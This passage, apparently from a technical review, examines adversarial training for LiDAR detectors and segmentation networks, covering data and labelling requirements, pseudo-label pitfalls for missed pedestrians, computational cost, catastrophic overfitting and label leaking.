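$G$ is the set of true boxes, $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detection loss, $D$ measures how much the scan has changed, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that change. $J$ is low when the scan has changed little but the loss against the true boxes is high. Removal and injection also depend on the true boxes, through their saliency scores.

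In the update, the label supplies the output that the network should have produced. BAFT uses it once more, for the clean scan.

The inner attack can work without the true label. Zhou and colleagues' blur doesn't use it, and a gradient attack can push the output away from the network's prediction on the clean scan. Leaving out the true label also avoids label leaking, in which the alteration reveals that label to the network. Label leaking is one reason to doubt some measurements of robustness.

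Removing the label from the training update is much harder. A network can be trained to give the same output before and after an attack, but a detector that reports no objects in any scan already does that perfectly, so training also needs some signal that ties the output to the objects on the road.

### Why robustness may take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even in a very simple problem. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each example is a list of $d$ numbers:

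$$x = y\mu + \sigma g$$

The vector $\mu$ is the class mean and has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The vector $g$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in each entry is much larger than the entry of $\mu$, but all $d$ entries together are still enough to identify the class.

A learner can average its examples multiplied by their labels, $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and classify a new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$. With high probability, one labelled example is enough to reduce the ordinary error to 1%.

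Now let an attacker change every entry of the input by up to $\epsilon$. A rough calculation shows why one example no longer suffices:

1. For a correctly classified input, the score $w\cdot x$ is about $d$ in size.
2. The attacker can reduce it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$.
3. After averaging $n$ examples, each entry of $w$ still contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. While this noise dominates, the attacker can take away about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
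4. This stays below $d$ only if $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

The attacker is exploiting the learner's leftover noise, and only more data removes it. Schmidt and colleagues make this exact. For $\epsilon$ between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, the averaging rule reaches a robust error of 1% with high probability if

$$n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

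If the class mean is itself random, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than

$$n = c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With $\epsilon$ fixed, a hundredfold increase in the number of entries therefore raises the requirement about tenfold, while ordinary learning still needs one example.

The gap depends on the data. In a second problem, where every entry is either $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can round each entry to the nearest allowed value. This removes small shifts, and so removes the need for extra data. LiDAR coordinates are continuous, so they can't be rounded this cleanly, although sorting points into voxels has a slightly similar effect.

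The theorem makes a data shortage plausible for LiDAR, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the shortage. The 312,000 coordinates in a scan of 104,000 points shouldn't be put into the bound, because neighbouring points usually lie on the same surface and are far from independent. The theorem also assumes two classes, while a detector outputs a list of boxes.

The image experiments show such a gap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly, even under attack. On new images, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one.

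Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer training can make this worse. Ordinary networks usually keep improving with more training, or at least don't decline. Under adversarial training, the error on attacked test images began to rise, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. The researchers call this robust overfitting.

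| Image dataset | Lowest error under attack during training | Error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping early avoids most of the damage. It made plain PGD training perform as well on CIFAR-10 as TRADES, a later method that had seemed clearly better, which means that much of the field's apparent progress had come from stopping at a good moment. But choosing when to stop requires attacked validation data with correct labels, which adds slightly to the labelling needed.

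Nobody appears to have tested either effect on LiDAR detectors or segmentation networks. One could test the data requirement by adversarially training the same detector on a tenth, a quarter and all of a dataset, and checking whether mAP under attack keeps rising with more data after clean mAP has levelled off. Measuring mAP under attack after each pass through the training set would be enough to test for robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained on the small KITTI set, so if either effect is strong in LiDAR, their results understate how much robustness adversarial training can provide.

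### How much labelling that means

Waymo has 158,361 training scans, about 43 times as many as KITTI's 3,712. But they come from 798 driving sequences of about 200 scans each, and consecutive scans show almost the same street. The data requirement in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is a number of independent examples, and by that measure Waymo's effective size probably lies between 798 and 158,361.

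Segmentation takes far more labels per scan. SemanticKITTI's 23,201 training scans have about 104,000 points each, which makes some 2.4 billion point labels in total. Annotators make fewer separate decisions than that, because a car or a stretch of road covers many points and remains in view over many scans. Even so, the number of labels helps explain why researchers look for ways around labelling.

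The money and time needed for labelling are harder to estimate. *Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Point Cloud Segmentation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites high annotation cost as a reason to learn from unlabelled scans, but gives no figure. It does note that annotators make more mistakes on distant, occluded and complex objects. Waymo's harder category consists of objects with only one to five LiDAR points, and with so few it isn't obvious where to draw the box. An attacker could also hide these objects by altering very little, so the labels are likely to be least accurate for the objects where robustness matters most.

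### Using the model's own prediction as the target

Because unlabelled scans are cheaper than labelled ones, researchers have tried to replace labels with the model's own predictions, pseudo-labels, or tasks that need no annotation. They tested predictions and pseudo-labels on images, and the annotation-free tasks on single objects and indoor rooms. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these substitutes as a defence for LiDAR detection or segmentation.

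Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, split a model's error under attack into its error on clean inputs and the changes in its answers when those inputs are attacked. Only the first part involves the true label. For networks trained on images, the second part is larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops from 87% on clean images to 47% under attack.

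The second part leads to a loss without $y$:

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(\theta, x) = \max_{x'\in\, x+\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for $x$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are equal. The inner attack searches for the $x'$ that changes the output most, and the update reduces that change.

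Virtual adversarial training, an older method, uses this loss with a single attack step to improve accuracy on clean images. TRADES adds it to the usual loss on clean labelled images. Uesato and colleagues applied it to unlabelled images with a stronger, multi-step attack. Their method raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 12.9 points over the methods that used only the labelled images.

But all three methods rely on a separate loss on labelled data to make the predictions correct. The smoothness loss would also need adapting for LiDAR. For segmentation, it can be applied to each point, as long as the attack only moves points. For detection, it would first need a rule for matching boxes between the clean and attacked scans, because an attack can change how many boxes the detector outputs.

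### Pseudo-labels, and the pedestrian they leave out

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction on an unlabelled input, stored and then treated as the correct answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use pseudo-labels in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, without attacks, on the labelled data.
2. Run it on the unlabelled data and store its predictions.
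3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets, treating the stored predictions as labels.

The first model only has to be accurate, because the robustness comes from step 3. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and accuracy on clean images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training with the same photographs gave 96.4% accuracy on clean images but 0% under attack, so the extra data gave no protection without the inner attack.

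They also measured the benefit of the true labels on SVHN. Adding 531,000 images with their labels removed to the original 73,000 labelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring those labels raised it by at most one more point.

Uesato and colleagues got a similar result with far fewer labels, 4,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack.

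| Dataset | Few labels only | Few labels plus unlabelled images | True labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Theory supports these results, at least in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem. Carmon and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy is also enough for robust accuracy, given enough unlabelled examples. The guarantee requires more data, since the constant in their bound for unlabelled examples is 72 times the one for labelled examples (288 against 4), but this matters little when unlabelled data is very easy to get.

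This method suits driving scans better than photographs in one respect, because relevant unlabelled data is easier to collect. Carmon and colleagues had to search a large image collection for suitable pictures, and they show that irrelevant ones slow learning. A test fleet can record as many unlabelled scans as needed, with the right sensor and on the right roads.

The problem with pseudo-labels is their quality. Uesato and colleagues say their method works only if adversarial training tolerates some wrong labels. A detector's pseudo-labels can also leave out objects, which can't happen with CIFAR-10 because every image gets exactly one of ten classes.

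Suppose an unlabelled scan contains three cars and a distant pedestrian represented by only eight points. The detector finds the cars but gives the pedestrian a confidence of $p = 0.2$, below its threshold, so the pseudo-label lists only the cars. For a candidate box around the pedestrian, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ if the label includes the pedestrian and $-\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't.

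When the scan has its true label, the inner attack moves the eight points to lower $p$, say to 0.05, and the training update then raises $p$. The detector learns to find the pedestrian despite the attack, as intended.

With the pseudo-label, the loss increases with $p$, so the attack instead moves the points to raise the predicted probability of a pedestrian, say to $p = 0.6$. The update then lowers $p$, so the detector learns to report nothing even for altered versions of the pedestrian that it would otherwise have found.

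Ordinary training on the same pseudo-label would also teach the network to miss the object, but less strongly. The gradient of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to the network's raw score (the number that a sigmoid function turns into $p$) equals $p$, so it is three times as large after the attack (0.6) as without it (0.2). These confidences are invented, but the direction of each step follows from the loss.

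Using the model's own prediction as the target does less harm, but the model still misses the pedestrian. The target for the box is then 0.2, so the update pulls $p$ back towards 0.2 after the attack instead of pushing it towards zero.

Leaving doubtful regions out of the loss, for example wherever the first model's confidence is between 0.1 and 0.5, partly solves the problem. Wrong labels in those regions then do no harm, but the model being trained also learns nothing from them. A pedestrian that the first model detected with a confidence of only 0.02 is still labelled as background. These misses don't cancel out over many scans as random errors might, because a detector tends to miss the same kinds of object.

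Such errors would probably be common. Even with fully labelled training scans, Zhang and colleagues' eight detectors average only 72.1 mAP when not under attack, and a model trained with a small share of the scans labelled would do worse.

Researchers are already working on LiDAR pseudo-labels to improve accuracy on unattacked scans when labels are scarce. *Learning from Spatio-temporal Correlation for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2024) identifies the poor quality of these pseudo-labels as a central problem and uses the sequence of scans to improve them. Its method aligns an unlabelled scan with a labelled one from nearly the same moment, copies the labels across, and then continues to scans further away in time. A pedestrian who appears as a few stray points in one scan may be easy to recognise two seconds later, so the sequence contains information that a single photograph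 lacks.

In *Exploring Scene Affinity for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Liu, Weng and colleagues use a teacher network to label scans for a student network, and mix pieces of several scenes to add variety. With labels for 1% of the data, they improved on earlier methods by 1.9% and 2.1% on two benchmarks. *RePL* (2026) also focuses on refining pseudo-labels for segmentation. None of these methods is a defence against attacks, but each could supply the labels for step 3 of Carmon and colleagues' method. Anyone who tries the combination should report results for pedestrians and cyclists separately, because a mean over classes could hide the failure described above.

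### Learning from the shape of the points

Another way to use fewer labels is to give the network a task whose answer comes from the data itself. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, tried three such tasks on point clouds of single objects. In the first, the network predicts how far an object has been rotated. In the second, the jigsaw task, an algorithm cuts the object into 27 or 64 cubes and shuffles them, and the network works out where each point came from. In the third, the network compresses the object and rebuilds it.

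The network first trains on one of these tasks, with or without attacks. It then learns to recognise the objects through normal adversarial training, which uses the true labels. On ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 37.9% to 52.1% for the best version of PointNet and from 62.0% to 67.4% for DGCNN, which also uses each point's neighbours.

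The attack could shift each coordinate by 0.05 in a cube with sides of length 2. For an object the length of a car, that is about 11 cm, close to the largest shift in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The objects are much easier to recognise than anything on a road, because each has 1,024 points sampled from a complete model. On ScanObjectNN, a set of real scans of indoor objects, the best PointNet gained only 1.8 percentage points, from 23.7% to 25.5%, though DGCNN gained 10.4.

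Sun and colleagues use self-supervision to get more robustness from the same labels, but they still use every label in the second stage. They also trained on the self-supervised and labelled tasks together, which didn't consistently help.

Huang, An and colleagues (2022), in *PointACL*, reduce the role of labels further. Their inner attack looks for the shift that most changes the network's internal features, so it needs no label:

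$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,e_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $e_\theta$ is the part of the network that turns a point cloud into features. Training then pulls the features of the clean and attacked versions together and pushes those of different objects apart. Afterwards Huang and colleagues freeze this part and use labels only to fit one linear layer on top of it.

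Under attack, the model correctly classified 27.51% of ModelNet40 objects, compared with 4.03% without adversarial training. For segmentation of S3DIS, a set of indoor rooms, the score rose from 13.82% to 39.08%. This segmentation task is the closest that any label-saving defence comes to labelling the points of a street. Both gains are large, but the model still misclassifies almost three quarters of the attacked objects.

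### When nobody has labelled the new scans

Labels are scarcest when a system moves to a new place or sensor. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to transfer what a model learned from a labelled source dataset to an unlabelled target dataset. In this literature, "adversarial training" often has a different meaning, which commonly causes confusion. In *LiOn-XA* (2024), for example, it means making the features of source and target scans hard to tell apart so that a model trained on one works on the other, not training a model to resist altered scans.

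Li and colleagues study attacks in this setting, but the attacks are on the labelled source data. Their source is SynLiDAR, a set of 198,396 scans generated with a game engine, and one of their targets is SemanticKITTI without its labels. When the source data is not attacked, the adapted model reaches an mIoU of 32.30 on SemanticKITTI. LENet reaches 64.7 after training on the real labels. It is a different network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that labels from the target streets still improve accuracy a great deal.

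Li and colleagues then build AdvSynLiDAR, a tampered version of the source data. PGD moves the points, shifting them more far from the sensor, where the cloud is sparse and changes are harder to notice. The attack also replaces true labels with the wrong classes that a model scores highest. Training on this version lowers the adapted model's mIoU to 15.28. They don't test the two changes separately, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from each.

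Their defence gives rare classes more weight during training, uses a decoder to restore the shape of the point cloud, and corrects pseudo-labels using high-confidence neighbouring points. It doesn't run an inner attack, so it is not adversarial training as defined here. The next table gives its mIoU on both targets.

| Training on tampered source data | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|
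| No defence | 15.28 | 27.75 |
| Defence without clean labels | 22.78 | 30.30 |
| Fine-tuning on 5% clean source data only | 26.17 | 35.66 |
| Defence and fine-tuning together | 26.89 | 37.60 |

The full defence's gain of 11.61 points on SemanticKITTI is the difference between the last row and the first. Fine-tuning only two layers of the network on a small share of clean, correctly labelled source scans provides 10.89 of those points by itself. The other techniques, which were designed to work without trusted labels, add 0.72.

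Li and colleagues also argue that rare classes such as people and bicyclists are fairly robust to tampering with the source. Their class scores on SemanticKITTI don't support this for bicyclists, whose IoU fell from 27.00 to 4.24 and recovered to 19.75 with the defence. For people, IoU fell from 24.91 to 18.50, and the defence without clean labels reduced it further, to 14.26.

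## Why does adversarial training take so much computation?

A team can reuse its labels each time it trains a model, but it has to repeat the computation. Most of that computation goes into the inner attack, which runs on every scan in every epoch (one pass through the training set). The team can't prepare the altered scans in advance, because each one depends on the network's weights at that point in training.

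### Counting the passes

To learn from a scan, a network does a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Ordinary training needs one such pair per scan. Each round of the inner attack needs another pair, to find out which way to move the points. An attack of $K$ rounds followed by one weight update therefore takes $K+1$ pairs, and a method that also trains on the clean scan, such as BAFT, takes $K+2$. For $F$ scans and $E$ epochs, the total without the clean scan is

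$$F \times E \times (K+1)$$

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports training times on small photographs that closely match this count. One epoch took 13.1 seconds with a method that needs one pair per image, 25.4 seconds with a one-round attack and 104.9 seconds with a seven-round attack. The attacks took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as the first method, and the formula gives 2 and 8.

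The next table illustrates the formula for LiDAR, assuming 80 epochs on KITTI's 3,712 training scans and 30 epochs on Waymo's 158,361.

| Pairs of passes | Ordinary training | $K=1$ | $K=10$ | $K=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 296,960 | 593,920 | 3.3 million | 12.2 million |
| Waymo | 4.75 million | 9.5 million | 52.3 million | 194.8 million |

The KITTI figure is a safe choice because *Voxel R-CNN* (2020), *Pyramid R-CNN* (2021) and *3D Cascade RCNN* (2022) all train for 80 epochs. Waymo recipes vary much more. *Voxel R-CNN* trains for 30 epochs, *Pyramid R-CNN* trains for 40 epochs on a fifth of the scans, and the *PV-RCNN* (2020) entry to Waymo's detection challenge trained for 80 epochs on 32 graphics cards. Even without an attack, the challenge entry needs ten times as many passes as *Pyramid R-CNN*. A team that switched from the challenge recipe to the *Pyramid R-CNN* recipe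 could therefore add a nine-round inner attack without increasing total computation, but it would lose some accuracy and some variety in the training data.

On eight TITAN Xp graphics cards, ordinary training on KITTI takes about 1.2 hours for PointPillars and 5 hours for PV-RCNN. If training time grows in proportion to the number of passes, training with a one-round inner attack would take about 2.4 hours for PointPillars and 10 hours for PV-RCNN. With a 40-round attack, it would take about 49 hours and 205 hours (eight and a half days), respectively. These are estimates, and the real times depend on how well the code uses the hardware.

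The extra computation occurs only during training. An adversarially trained detector has the same layers as an ordinary one and needs one forward pass per scan on the road, whereas purification adds computation to every scan.

The computation required also explains why Zhang and colleagues trained with a one-round attack in the main detection study. They compared two adversarial methods on eight detectors and three attacks, in 48 training runs. Together, these runs took about as much computation as 120 ordinary runs. With the 40 rounds used in their perturbation test, they would have taken as much as 1,992.

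### Extra costs on LiDAR data

The formula counts every pass as the same amount of computation, which is roughly true for images. On point clouds, the attack also has to do some computation between passes.

When points move, a voxel network has to sort them into voxels again. In ordinary training, the computer can do this ahead of time while the graphics card works on earlier scans. During an attack, each round moves the points, so the sorting can't start until the round ends. Skipping it would save time but make the attack almost useless. When Zhang and colleagues left the points in their original voxels, SECOND kept 98.63% of its mAP under a 10 cm PGD attack. It kept 70.80% when they sorted the points again and also reversed the direction of the shifts, which worked better in practice.

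A removal attack has to rank the points by saliency. Ranking 104,000 points takes little computation, but each new ranking needs fresh gradients, which require another forward and backward pass. An attack that deletes 2% of the points over ten rounds removes about 208 per round. Deleting all 2,080 in a single round requires only one ranking, which saves computation but trains the model against a weaker attack.

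Injection leaves the real points where they are, so each has a distance of zero to its own copy. Computing the Chamfer distance therefore requires a search only for the 164 new points, which takes about 17 million comparisons in a cloud of 104,000 points. Comparing every point of one cloud with every point of the other would take more than 10 billion.

Attacks with physical objects take the most computation because they require simulating what the sensor would record. The *ATLAS* benchmark divides the view into 2,651 horizontal angles and 64 beams, or about 170,000 rays, and checks every spoofed point against the real surfaces on its ray. Its spoofing attacks don't depend on the detector's weights, so its developers could generate the altered scans once and test nine detectors on them. A team could likewise generate and store such scans for training, and then train on them with little more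 computation than ordinary training takes.

This saving isn't possible when an attacker optimises an object's shape against the detector, because the best shape changes as the detector's weights change. With a ten-round attack, the Waymo example above would need about 47.5 million simulated scans. Tu and colleagues call adversarial training infeasible in this situation.

Each new architecture or sensor also requires repeating the full computation, because the inner attack has to search for the weaknesses of the network being trained. Covering several kinds of attack adds further runs or rounds.

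### Reusing gradients

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also give the gradient for the input, with little extra computation. Ordinary training does not use this input gradient.

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
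3. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch, $m$ times in all, and then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.
5. Divide the number of epochs by $m$, so that the total number of passes stays the same as in ordinary training.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, a common image classifier.

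| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-round PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45% | 33.20% | 816 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96% | 46.19% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 rounds | 87.25% | 45.29% | 5,418 |

With $m=8$, free training was as robust as seven-round PGD training and took about a seventh of the time. Both methods had much lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, and free training's was slightly lower than PGD training's.

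Carrying the perturbation over to the next batch fits LiDAR badly. It makes sense for images, which all have the same grid of pixels, but point number 500 in one LiDAR scan has no relation to point number 500 in the next, and the number of points varies between scans. A range-view network could carry over a perturbation of its range image, but a point or voxel network would need a new starting perturbation for each scan. Wong and colleagues suspect that carrying over helps mainly because the attack doesn't start from zero, in which case a random start would be enough.

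The other difficulty with free training is that it repeats each batch, so with $m=8$ the 80 epochs on KITTI become ten passes through the data. Detector recipes randomly flip, rotate and rescale each scan on each pass, so the network would train on ten versions of a scan instead of the 80 it gets in ordinary training. KITTI is small, so this loss of variety could matter.

Other methods, such as the one in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), store each image's perturbation and continue from it in the next epoch. The stored perturbations take up memory, as *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) notes. Storing three four-byte coordinates for each point in a scan of 104,000 points takes 1.25 megabytes, so KITTI would need about 4.6 gigabytes and Waymo nearly 200, which fits easily on a disk but not in a graphics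 card's memory. The code would also have to apply each epoch's random rotation to the stored perturbations.

### Training with a single attack step

Wong and colleagues went back to the single-step fast gradient sign method, which researchers had dismissed for training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. They changed the starting point by first moving the input to a random place within the budget. They then take one step of 1.25 times the budget and bring the result back inside. This takes two pairs of passes per image. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with training times on one graphics card.

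| Inner attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-round PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| The same, step 1.25 times the budget | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| The same, step twice the budget | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 rounds | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" describes its FGSM training method as being as effective as PGD training. That is true when the method is compared with the 45.80% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues had published. But in the paper's own experiment, PGD training with the same modern settings scored 4.6 points higher than the FGSM method and took almost six times as long.

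Adversarial training can be made much faster without changing the attack. Mądry and colleagues' original recipe would have taken 4,966 minutes. On the same hardware, a learning rate that rises and then falls, together with lower-precision arithmetic, let PGD training reach 45% accuracy under attack in 17.5 minutes, though with a different network. Replacing PGD with a single-step attack reduced this to 6.3 minutes. LiDAR teams may have less to gain, because *PV-RCNN* and *Pyramid R-CNN* already use a varying learning rate.

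Many faster methods have followed. Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty of them in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same networks and training settings, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, multi-round PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds, while LIET, a single-step method, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. Wong and colleagues' method took 1,902 seconds but reached only 43.1%, and its three runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 5.3 points). Pan and Yao helped invent LIET, so an independent comparison would be welcome, but they have published their code.

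Averaging the weights over the course of training added about 6 points to the 44.3% that PGD training reached without it, and took only one more minute of computing. The technique isn't specific to images and would be easy to try on a detector.

### Starting from a trained detector

A team could also add a few epochs of adversarial training to a detector it has already trained in the ordinary way. Ten epochs with a seven-round attack take 80 pairs of forward and backward passes per scan, as many as the full KITTI recipe without attacks. Both stages together would take twice as much computation as ordinary training alone, compared with eight times as much for 80 adversarial epochs from scratch.

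Adding ten epochs of adversarial training after ordinary training would certainly save computation, but the detector's robustness would have to be measured. The detector may already have learned to rely on the fine geometry that attacks corrupt, and ten epochs may not be enough to undo that. Results on images are mildly encouraging, since Wong and colleagues' networks started from random weights and needed only ten epochs of seven-round PGD training to reach 45% accuracy under attack.

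### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0.00% scores in Wong and colleagues' table are examples of what they named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-round attacks but still resists the single-step attack it trains on.

A simple curve shows how both can be true. Let $s$ be the distance moved in the attack direction, with $s=1$ at the edge of the budget, and suppose that the loss rises above its clean value by

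$$4s(1-s)$$

The slope at $s=0$ is positive, so a single-step attack moves all the way to $s=1$, where the extra loss is back to zero. A multi-round attack takes smaller steps and finds the peak at $s=0.5$. A network with this kind of loss surface appears perfectly robust to the single-step attack, so training with that attack favors such a surface and leaves out the inputs between $s=0$ and $s=1$.

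Findings from two studies fit this explanation. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the network's loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before catastrophic overfitting begins. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. In this comparison, the trigger is the pattern that the training attack leaves on its inputs.

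Pan (2026) recorded the collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat of the training that saved the network every 25 batches, most of the drop happened within 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose at the same time, so a team that watched only clean accuracy and the training loss would miss the collapse.

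He then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of earlier weights to those of the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level throughout, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%. He argues that the weights drift because the training loss is nearly flat in this direction and nothing corrects the drift.

The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described is a different problem, because it develops gradually and also affects multi-round training. But *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both problems to the network losing features that several classes share.

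### Remedies, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to run PGD on a small batch periodically and stop training when accuracy collapses. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% accuracy under attack this way for the network trained with attacks that started from zero, but clean accuracy dropped to 71.14% because training ended so early.

A random start has limited benefit. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) doubled the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and got 22.24% accuracy under attack with Wong and colleagues' method, compared with 30.65% for ten-round PGD training. The paper says a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, so a straight line approximates the loss better. Smaller steps have the same effect, and the *LAW* paper reports no collapse with a step of 4/255 of the pixel range, but the network then trains against a weaker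 attack.

*SORA* (2026) also lists methods that adjust the step size during training. Other methods add a penalty to the loss. GradAlign penalises gradients that point in different directions at neighbouring inputs. In Pan and Yao's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for multi-round PGD training, the method it was meant to replace. The thesis on abnormal examples proposes a penalty that discourages them and takes much less computation, and says that it also improves robustness. Pan and Yao's figures don't support the claim about robustness. Their version reached 47.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.7% on CIFAR-100, while N-FGSM, which just uses more random noise, reached 47.8% and 24.9%.

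Pan's remedy follows from the drift. Training keeps a running average of the weights,

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

and after each epoch it measures accuracy under ten-round PGD on held-out images. If this has fallen too far below its best value, the average replaces the current weights and training continues. Without this guard, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. With it, none did, and four runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. The guard depends on the average staying healthy. In plain single-step training the average eventually drifts too, and resetting to it fails, so Pan combines the guard with extra loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered images close together.

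### The risk for LiDAR detectors

All these remedies come from experiments on image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues trained their detectors with one-round attacks, so the risk applies to those detectors too. Five of the eight clearly avoided a complete collapse, since they kept a mAP between 35 and 70 against 40 rounds of PGD. The other three, SECOND, PDV and Part-A², are harder to judge. Their scores rise under attack, which means the attack failed, and a failed attack can't rule out a collapse. In Pan's experiments, for example, a collapsed network kept 86% accuracy against a three-round attack, but a ten-round attack broke it.

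Single-step attacks are also likely to be less reliable on voxel networks. Zhang and colleagues trained with a budget of 5 cm, and SECOND's voxels are 5 cm wide. A full 5 cm shift along one horizontal axis moves any point into the next voxel, so the straight-line approximation that a single step relies on is poor.

Checking for a collapse during training would take little computation. If a team attacked 100 labelled validation scans with ten rounds of PGD after each of the 80 epochs on KITTI, it would need about 80,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, adding 13% to the 593,920 that one-round training needs. For a voxel network, the team should first check that the ten-round attack substantially lowers the accuracy of an undefended detector.

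## Can the measured robustness be trusted?

After adversarial training against moved points, SECOND, PDV and Part-A² all score higher under attack than on clean scans. SECOND scores 84.99 mAP under attack and 65.62 on clean scans, PDV scores 87.61 and 71.65, and Part-A² scores 83.29 and 72.68. Zhang and colleagues call SECOND's rise from 49.3 to 84.99 a remarkable improvement and its loss of clean accuracy a drawback, but they don't comment on the attacked score being higher than the clean one.

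No detector in the study, however it was trained, scores above 77.43 on clean scans, so these three score higher on the altered scans than any detector does on clean ones. If the attack had simply failed, their scores would have stayed near their clean values. The rise of 11 to 19 points suggests that the alterations gave the detectors useful information, most likely about the true boxes, which the attack uses to compute its gradients.

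### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same oddity, which they called label leaking, with photographs. After they trained a classifier on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, it was much more accurate on such images than on clean ones.

A two-class example shows how an alteration can reveal the answer. Suppose that $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and that a simple classifier goes by the sign of $w\cdot x$. With the usual logistic loss, the fast gradient sign method changes the input by

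$$-\epsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$$

The attack therefore subtracts the pattern $\mathrm{sgn}(w)$ from every example of class $+1$ and adds it to every example of class $-1$. This lowers the simple classifier's score for the right class. But a more flexible network that trains on many such examples can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the class from its sign.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it didn't. Labels leaked for 79 of 10,000 test images with an older classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had noticed this because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

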